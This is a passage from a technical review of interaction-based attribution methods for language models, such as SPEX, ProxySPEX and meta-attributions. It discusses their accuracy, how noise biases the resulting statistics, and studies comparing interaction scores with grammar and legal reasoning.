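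A mean squared error of 0.001 means a typical score is off by about 0.03. Whether that is small depends on how much the pairs' scores differ. If a word's three strongest partners have exact scores of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.07, the estimates will nearly always rank the first partner highest but will often swap the other two. A rank-based measure such as ARR is sensitive to such swaps.

No approximation method is best in every case. SVARM-IQ estimated pair scores better than KernelSHAP-IQ for an image classifier but worse on data about house prices and bike rentals. The open-source library *shapiq* (2024) provides a common interface to these methods and includes 100 benchmark problems. Its results also show that the best method depends on the application, so a linguistic study can't assume that the best method in another field will be best for language.

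### SPEX and inputs of a thousand words

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reach much longer inputs by assuming that only a few of the 2ⁿ possible interactions matter. They describe a model's outputs with Fourier coefficients, one for each set of tokens. The coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(S), summed over all subsets S.

Multiplying a pair's coefficient by four gives its second difference averaged over all contexts with equal weight. In the example, *not–good* has a coefficient of −0.675, so its average second difference is −2.7. Pure effects could describe the same outputs, but they amplify noise because the pure effect of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, and small errors in those outputs accumulate.

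SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. Run the model on three specially designed groups of masked inputs. In the standard setting, each group sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal the total in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
2. Repeat each group with certain tokens switched between kept and removed. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched tokens. The pattern of signs over the repetitions therefore identifies the set, much as a barcode identifies a product. An error-correcting code, the kind that engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, determines which tokens to switch.
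3. Subtract each coefficient found from the bins of the other groups. This may leave a large coefficient alone in its bin, so the search continues until nothing new turns up.

Anyone can then calculate SII or STII from the coefficients without running the model again. For a pair, SII is 4 Σ F(R)/(|R| − 1), summed over the even-sized sets R that contain both tokens.

The standard setting takes 21,504 runs for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. It therefore takes fewer runs than exact scoring only for sentences of 15 tokens or more. Its main strength is that a hundred times as many inputs require only twice as many runs.

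Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT judging the sentiment of film reviews and on a small Llama model answering questions from two datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The inputs are words, except in HotpotQA, where they are sentences. They measured faithfulness by R², which is 1 if the explanation perfectly predicts the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average output. The pair method in the table, Faith-Banzhaf, resembles Faith-Shap but weights all subsets equally.

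| Task and length | Single inputs (LIME) | Singles and pairs (Faith-Banzhaf) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

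SPEX beats the single-input method in every row, but it doesn't always beat the pair method where both can run. With 32 to 63 sentences from HotpotQA, the pair method scored 0.59 and SPEX 0.57. In short film reviews, pairs capture nearly everything that single words miss, but in short HotpotQA inputs, much of the joint effect belongs to larger groups. An index limited to pairs must include that effect in the pair scores.

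In a changed version of the trolley problem, for example, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that four words, both occurrences of *trolley* plus *pulling* and *lever*, had a strong joint effect that pushed the model towards that answer. A pair index would spread this effect over six pairs. One of them, *pulling* and *lever*, is a verb with its object, but its score would come partly from the model's familiarity with the original puzzle.

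The R² values are also weaker evidence of accurate SII scores than they seem. Each test input keeps each word with a probability of one half, so nearly all inputs made from a 100-word text keep between 35 and 65 words. SII weights every context size equally, so about 70 per cent of its weight falls outside that range. A set of coefficients could predict the model's output on half-masked texts very well and still give poor SII scores if the model behaves differently on fragments or nearly complete sentences.

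### ProxySPEX

SPEX is hard to use on large models mainly because it needs tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number by exploiting a second regularity. When a set of tokens has a large coefficient, the sets with one token fewer usually do too. On samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80 per cent of those smaller sets.

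Decision trees suit this pattern because they split on one token at a time, so they find a small set first and then extend it. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains a large collection of small trees to predict the outputs. It then computes the trees' coefficients exactly, without running the model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full list.

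On sentiment and image captioning, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. It was only roughly three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image model, because training the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, its explanations were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than those of an additive model. It is unclear which language model produced the results on DROP and HotpotQA, because the main text lists two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the appendix lists one with 3 billion.

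The method is attractive for studying grammar because it needs far fewer runs than exact scores. For a 20-token sentence, the largest budget that Butler and colleagues used in their comparisons, 8n·log₂(n), comes to about 690 runs, while exact scores need more than a million. But their inputs all had at least 60 parts, and most of the reviews and passages ran to hundreds of words, so researchers should check the method's ranking of pairs in a single sentence against exact scores before relying on it.

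### When interactions aren't sparse

Both methods can fail when their assumptions don't hold. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without sparsity. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do badly when sets of five inputs have large coefficients but their subsets don't.

The bracket language Dyck-2 has this second problem. For an ideal classifier of `()[]` under the bracket swap, the coefficients of the empty set, the two matched pairs and the whole string are the same size, and the coefficient of each single bracket is zero. When the other brackets are random, swapping one bracket doesn't change the chance that the string is well formed. Splitting on one bracket therefore gives a tree no information, so the trees have no useful first split from which to find a matched pair.

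Scores for longer strings are harder to approximate. A string of 20 brackets has ten matched pairs and 1,024 coefficients of equal size, so keeping the largest 200 would discard most of the rule. Only one random mask in 1,024 leaves such a string well formed. About half the time, 690 random runs would miss every well-formed case, and the classifier would then seem to always answer no. The choice of inputs can matter more than their number, since swapping at most two brackets at a time identifies every partner in only 211 runs.

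A network that treats any blank as an error causes the opposite difficulty. Its single pure effect spreads evenly over all 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients, so no search for a few large ones can succeed. In general, a pure effect of t tokens spreads over 2^t coefficients. A three-word idiom is therefore easy to represent, with only eight coefficients, but an effect that depends on a whole clause is hard to represent.

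### Noise weakens correlations

Even an estimator that is right on average can mislead a linguistic study, because errors in the scores change the statistics that researchers calculate from them. Suppose a study correlates the scores with syntactic distance. Each estimated score is the exact score plus an error. If the errors have nothing to do with syntactic distance, they leave the covariance between score and distance unchanged, but they increase the spread of the scores. A correlation divides the covariance by the spread, so it shrinks:

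observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability.

Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between pairs. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and a rough guide for rank correlations. Since error variance falls in proportion to the number of samples, one can work out how a true correlation of 0.2 would appear at different budgets:

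| Samples | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| starting budget | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 times as many | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 16 times as many | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The same approximation error matters more in a sentence whose exact pair scores vary less. With a mean squared error of 0.001, the reliability is 0.91 if the exact scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.47 if their standard deviation is 0.03.

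Singhvi and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.07 for GPT-2, which noise in the scores may have weakened. If the scores' reliability were 0.25, the true correlation would be −0.14, which is still weak. For the true correlation to be −0.3, the reliability would have to be about 0.05, meaning the scores would be almost entirely noise.

Unequal noise can also create a false difference between models. If the true correlation is −0.1 in both, but the scores have a reliability of 0.8 in one and 0.1 in the other, the study will find about −0.09 and −0.03. (This is one more possible contributor to the reversed finding on GPT-2 and BERT.)

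### Noise makes vectors longer

Errors that are unrelated to grammar weaken a correlation, but they can strengthen a score that is a length. Singhvi and colleagues use such a score, the length of a list with one interaction for each word in the vocabulary. If x is the exact list and e the error, with an average of zero, then

average of ‖x + e‖² = ‖x‖² + total variance of e.

The earlier example with *soup*, *weather* and *news* had interactions of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, which give a squared length of 0.38. If each number gains an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average squared length rises by 0.12 to 0.50, so the length grows from 0.62 to about 0.71. For a pair with no interaction, the length grows from 0 to about 0.35. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, small errors accumulate over 50,000 numbers instead of three.

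An estimate from random orders is noisier when a pair's interaction varies more from one context to another. Pairs close to the predicted word probably vary more, because removing nearby words tends to change the prediction most. Uneven noise of this kind could create a false decline with distance, whereas equal noise would only blur the differences between pairs. Suppose the true length is 0.4 at every distance, and the total noise variance is 0.22 at distance one and 0.07 at distance six. The measured lengths would be about 0.62 and 0.48, roughly the averages that Singhvi and colleagues found for GPT-2. Noise alone could produce a decline of that size, although these noise levels are invented and part of the decline is probably real.

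Comparing pairs at the same positions removes the problem only if the noise depends only on position. Suppose the two words of an idiom interact strongly when a third word is present and hardly at all without it. Because their interaction varies between contexts, the idiom gets a higher score than a pair with the same average interaction but a steady effect.

Taking the absolute value of a single score has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a pair's exact score is 0 and the typical error is 0.03, the absolute value of its estimated score will average about 0.025.

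### Checks a study could report

The most direct way to check an estimator is to run it on 14-token sentences with the budget planned for longer ones, and compare both the scores and the final statistic, such as ARR, with the exact results. Zhang and colleagues did part of this by computing exact benefits for short sentences. Passing the check doesn't guarantee accuracy at 50 tokens, but a method that fails at 14 is unlikely to be accurate at 50.

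For longer sentences, the researcher can estimate everything twice with independent random samples. If the two sets of scores are equally noisy, the correlation between them estimates the reliability of one set, and dividing an observed correlation by the square root of that reliability roughly corrects for the noise. Two samples also fix the problem with lengths if the researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Independent errors cancel out on average, so the expected sum is the squared length of the exact list, which is zero for a pair with no interaction.

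Comparisons with grammar often depend on how the scores rank, so a study should also show how the ranks change as the number of runs grows. Researchers could double the number of runs several times and report how often each word's strongest partner changes. If the ranks keep changing, there are too few runs.

Stable ranks are weaker evidence, because an estimator can settle on the wrong answer. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a simpler variant of KernelSHAP-IQ that works well with few runs but doesn't converge to the exact pair scores. On the DistilBERT task, its mean squared error never reached 0.001, whatever the budget. Comparing the estimates with exact scores would expose that error, but repeating them wouldn't. For 200 sentences of 14 tokens, the comparison takes about 3.3 million runs of DistilBERT, or 12 to 16 hours on the laptop.

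## Token interactions in larger models

Most comparisons of interaction scores with grammar use BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, which are small by current standards. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study comparing the scores with parses in models with billions of parameters. Researchers have computed interactions in models of that size, using SPEX, ProxySPEX and other methods, but have checked the results against things other than grammar, such as people's sense of which words belong together or lawyers' views of which facts matter.

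Baniecki and colleagues ran the first kind of check on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. Their score is also interesting for syntax because, unlike SII and STII, it can have a direction, as dependency links do.

### A game played over attributions

Instead of the model's output, Baniecki and colleagues look at how much token j changes the attribution of token i. They start from any attribution method, keep token i in the input together with some set S of other tokens, remove the rest, and run the method on what remains. This defines a new game, whose players are all the tokens except i:

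νᵢ(S) = the attribution of i when the input contains only i and the tokens in S.

The meta-attribution of j to i, written j→i, is the Shapley value of j in this game. It is the change in i's attribution when j is added, averaged over all orders of adding the tokens other than i. The individual effect of i, νᵢ(∅), is its attribution when it is alone. The individual effect and the meta-attributions to i add up to i's ordinary attribution.

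In *not very good*, suppose the attribution method is itself the Shapley value. The attribution of *good* then depends on its company:

| Other words present | Attribution of *good* |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| not | 0.5 |
| very | 2.5 |
| not, very | 1.2 |

*Not* lowers the attribution by 1.5 when added first and by 1.3 when added after *very*. Its influence on *good* is the average of these changes, −1.4. The same calculation gives *very* an influence of 0.6.

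The influence of *good* on *not* is also −1.4, and the two directions add up to the pair's STII, −2.8. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the directions sum to STII for every model and input, and their proof also shows that the two are always equal. The Shapley version of the score is therefore symmetric, although its notation gives it a direction. The same construction gives SII if a token's attribution is defined as the drop in output when that token is removed from whichever tokens are present. Each direction then equals the full SII score, −2.7 for *not* and *good*, so this version is symmetric too.

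### Where the directions differ

Asymmetry appears with gradient-based attribution methods. The paper's example is f = x₁ + x₁·x₂², with zero as the baseline for both inputs. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 10, of which 1 comes from x₁ alone and 9 from the two inputs together. x₂ contributes nothing on its own.

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂→x₁ | x₁→x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
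| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution, Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution, Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution, Gradient × Input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

Integrated Hessians give x₂ a score of 4 for its individual effect, although the output stays at 0 when x₂ is the only input present. Part of the joint effect leaks into the single-input terms, leaving the pair with only 4 of its 9 units. This leakage happens because the method applies Integrated Gradients twice, and both times all the inputs move away from the baseline together, so the other input is partly present even when the method is supposed to isolate one. Meta-attributions avoid this by removing the other inputs before measuring the individual effect.

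The last row adds up to 28 because Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output, produces attributions that don't necessarily sum to the output. Meta-attributions divide up the attribution they start from, so any faults in it carry over.

### Influence is not dependency

In *cold soup*, *cold* depends grammatically on *soup*. I don't think the interaction scores support identifying *soup* as the head, even if *soup* turned out to influence *cold* more than *cold* influences *soup*.

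In the example above, x₁ influences x₂ twice as strongly as x₂ influences x₁ under Integrated Gradients. But neither input governs the other, since the joint effect disappears if either is missing. The method gives two thirds of the joint effect to x₂ because the function squares it, and x₂ loses that share when x₁ is removed. So with two inputs, the direction of influence reflects only how the attribution method splits a shared effect.

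A second example comes from a transformer with 760 parameters that Baniecki and colleagues trained to add and subtract integers from −9 to 9. They trained it with a mask token so that it gives the average answer when part of the problem is hidden. When a problem subtracts −5, neither the minus sign nor the −5 changes the average answer by itself, but together they raise it by 5. A perfect model would therefore have an STII of 5 for the pair, or 2.5 in each direction. The researchers used AttnLRP, an attribution method that passes the output score back through the network's layers to the input tokens. The minus sign raised the attribution of −5 by 5.38 instead of 2.5, while −5 lowered the attribution of the minus sign by 1.95 instead of raising it by 2.5.

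There is no grammatical reason to expect a consistent direction either. In *not good*, *not* depends on *good* but reverses its contribution. In *the keys are*, the subject depends on the verb but determines its form. Word order also affects direction, because a token in an autoregressive model can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Testing whether the direction of interactions matches that of dependencies would therefore require comparing links where the head comes first with links where it comes last. Baniecki and colleagues don't run such a test or claim that the two directions match.

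### Gemma 3 on 21 prompts

The language experiment covers eight Gemma 3 models, two at each size of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. One is the pre-trained version, which has only learned to continue text, and the other is the instruction-tuned version, further trained to follow requests. Each model answered 21 prompts, with answers of up to 100 tokens. The researchers computed AttnLRP attributions for the prompt tokens, averaged them over the answer tokens, and estimated the meta-attributions by regression. They used 32(d − 1) sets of kept tokens for a prompt of d tokens, so a 40-token prompt gets 1,248 of more than a trillion possible sets.

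The prompts are short. One is a question about whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest, another is a request for a radiology report label, and others contain a sarcastic complaint, a loop of code and a legal clause. In each prompt, people marked two to four pairs of tokens that should interact. The marked words include compounds (*olive oil*), a place name (*Circular Quay*), an idiom (*dead giveaway*), a negation (*not bad*) and an adjective with its noun (*interesting museums*).

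Some of these pairs are also dependency links, but the study doesn't test for syntax. The annotators looked for words that combine in meaning, and the study has no parses and no comparison with unlinked words at the same distance. A score that was just higher for neighbouring words would also be high for *olive oil* and *not bad*.

The measure is recall: the share of marked pairs that rank among the top K per cent of a prompt's interactions, for K up to 15. A pair's score is the larger of its two meta-attributions, ignoring sign. For the first-order baseline, the researchers add the two tokens' ordinary attributions and then drop the sign of the sum. They chose this order deliberately, to push down pairs whose attributions cancel, because those are the pairs a first-order method can't see. It makes the baseline easy to beat on negation, as *not very good* shows when Shapley values supply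 the attributions:

| Pair | Size of the sum | Sum of the sizes | Meta-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| not–good | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| not–very | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| very–good | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The baseline puts *not–good* last. Adding the sizes of the attributions instead would put it first, with no interaction score at all.

The ranking may also favour meta-attributions because it takes the better of each marked pair's two directed scores and ranks it against all d(d − 1) directed scores. If the scores it is ranked against are counted separately for each direction, as the description suggests, a marked pair with two independent random scores has about a 28 per cent chance of reaching the top 15 per cent. The baseline gives both directions the same score, so its chance is 15 per cent.

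Baniecki and colleagues plot recall as curves without giving the values. They write that both methods capture more of the pairs as K grows, but this is true of any ranking. They found no significant differences between model sizes. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the 21 prompts have two to four pairs each, or at most 84 in total, and with so few pairs a gap of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

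The pre-trained and instruction-tuned models did differ in their interaction scores. The researchers attribute this to pre-trained models misunderstanding some prompts and so answering them wrongly. That is plausible, but each model was scored on its own answer, so the scores may differ because the answers do. Scoring one fixed answer in all eight models would separate this effect from differences in the interactions themselves.

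The individual examples are more suggestive. In the radiology prompt, the head noun *embolism* raises the attribution of its dependent, *pulmonary*, while *pulmonary* lowers that of *embolism*. Meaning explains this just as well as grammar does, because *pulmonary* says little without a noun, and *embolism* in a report on a chest scan already implies the lungs. For the vegan recipe, the researchers single out *is–vegan* and *honey–butter* as key to the model's comprehension. *Honey* and *butter* are adjacent, while *is* and *vegan* have five words between them. Neither pair connects *vegan* to *honey*, the connection that decides the answer.

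They also highlight strong interactions between pieces of the same word, such as *class* and *ify*. Singhvi and colleagues had found the opposite in XLM-RoBERTa, where pieces of a word interacted less than adjacent tokens in general. The models and scores differ, and a few chosen examples don't disprove an average tendency, but the conflict would be easy to investigate.

Baniecki and colleagues call the language analysis a "qualitative showcase of a few prompts" and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness. Their stronger evidence comes from models that match text with images. They put four labelled pictures in a grid and measured the share of the interaction between each object's name and its own picture, which would be 0.25 by chance. When the text named all four objects, one attribution method for the CLIP model scored 0.25, and its meta-attribution version scored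 0.84. Varying what replaced removed words changed such scores by at most 0.05. These scores are far more stable than those on Dyck-2, but nobody has shown the same stability for prompts to Gemma.

### Interactions behind legal judgments

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used interactions to examine whether models that reach the right legal judgment do so for good reasons. They studied two general models with 14 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and two models built for law, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B. They drew 100 cases at random from each of five datasets, two in English and three in Chinese.

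Two senior lawyers picked ten informative phrases in each case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden, usually because it described someone else's actions. Ten phrases have 1,024 subsets, so the researchers could run the model on all of them. They replaced removed phrases with learned baseline values, following Ren and colleagues, and left the rest of the text in place.

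The method describes the model's output with two kinds of interaction between phrases. An AND interaction is a pure effect that counts only when all its phrases are present. An OR interaction counts when at least one of its phrases is present, which suits phrases that can substitute for each other. The method divides the output between the two kinds to minimize the total size of the interactions. An AND interaction is "reliable" if it includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR interaction is reliable in proportion to its share of relevant phrases.

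Chen and colleagues conclude that over half of the interactions rest on unreasonable or incorrect grounds, in both the legal and the general models. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and slightly injures him, and then Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM correctly gives "assault" as the charge against Andy, but only 41.5 per cent of the interaction strength is reliable, compared with 44.5 per cent for BAI-Law. The largest effects in SaulLM include −1.04 for *death* and +0.93 for *with a shovel*, both of which concern Bob.

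The experiment can't show whether SaulLM used the syntax to link the shovel to Bob, as a reader would, so the apparent failure of grammar may not be one. *Andy* and *Bob* are not among the ten phrases, so they are present in every run, and no interaction between *Bob* and *hit* could appear. The two largest unreliable effects also involve only one phrase each, so they aren't interactions in the sense of SII or STII. Any AND interaction that contains a forbidden phrase counts as unreliable, even one that reduces the death's effect on the output based on who caused it.

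Similar doubts apply to the finding on cancellation. Chen and colleagues report that positive and negative interactions mostly offset each other, with 63 to 98 per cent cancelling in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset (the exception is SaulLM on European human rights cases, at 30 per cent). They treat this as a sign of ambiguity in the model's judgment, but the sensible sentiment model for *not very good* would also show heavy cancellation. If all its pure effects count as AND interactions, their sizes add up to 7.6 and their sum is −0.4, so about 95 per cent cancels. Negation produces this pattern whenever *good* has a positive effect and *not good* has a larger negative one.

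The researchers also found that small groups of phrases dominate, and say this challenges the belief that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. But the prompt they describe asks for the charge in one word, and they score that word immediately, so the result concerns quick answers given with no room for written reasoning.

The most convincing result is visible in the model's answers, without interaction scores. In a robbery case, SaulLM answered "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, and "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. The reliability ratio doesn't detect this problem, since it was higher for the volunteer (84.0 per cent), where the answer was wrong, than for the judge (81.4 per cent). One interaction, between the occupation, *a day's work* and *belongings*, fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the judge was changed to a volunteer.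 It counts as reliable because *belongings* is a relevant phrase.

### The nearest tests of syntax

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that an input usually yields 50 to 150 sizeable AND and OR interactions, and that these often correspond to interpretable phrases. Comparing the groups of interacting tokens with a parser's phrases, with random stretches of the same length as a baseline, would measure how often they correspond.

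*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also applies second derivatives to larger models, but it combines them into one score per token, so it gives no pairwise scores to compare with a syntax tree.

The studies that do use parses at this scale use them to train probes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and found that their accuracy depended most on the distance between the two linked words and the depth of the link in the tree. An interaction study would have to control for both as well. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores its probes separately for each of the 42 dependency types in its newspaper data. Interaction scores should be broken down the same way, because a model might combine *not* with *good* far more strongly than *the* with *soup*, and an average over all links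 would hide the difference.
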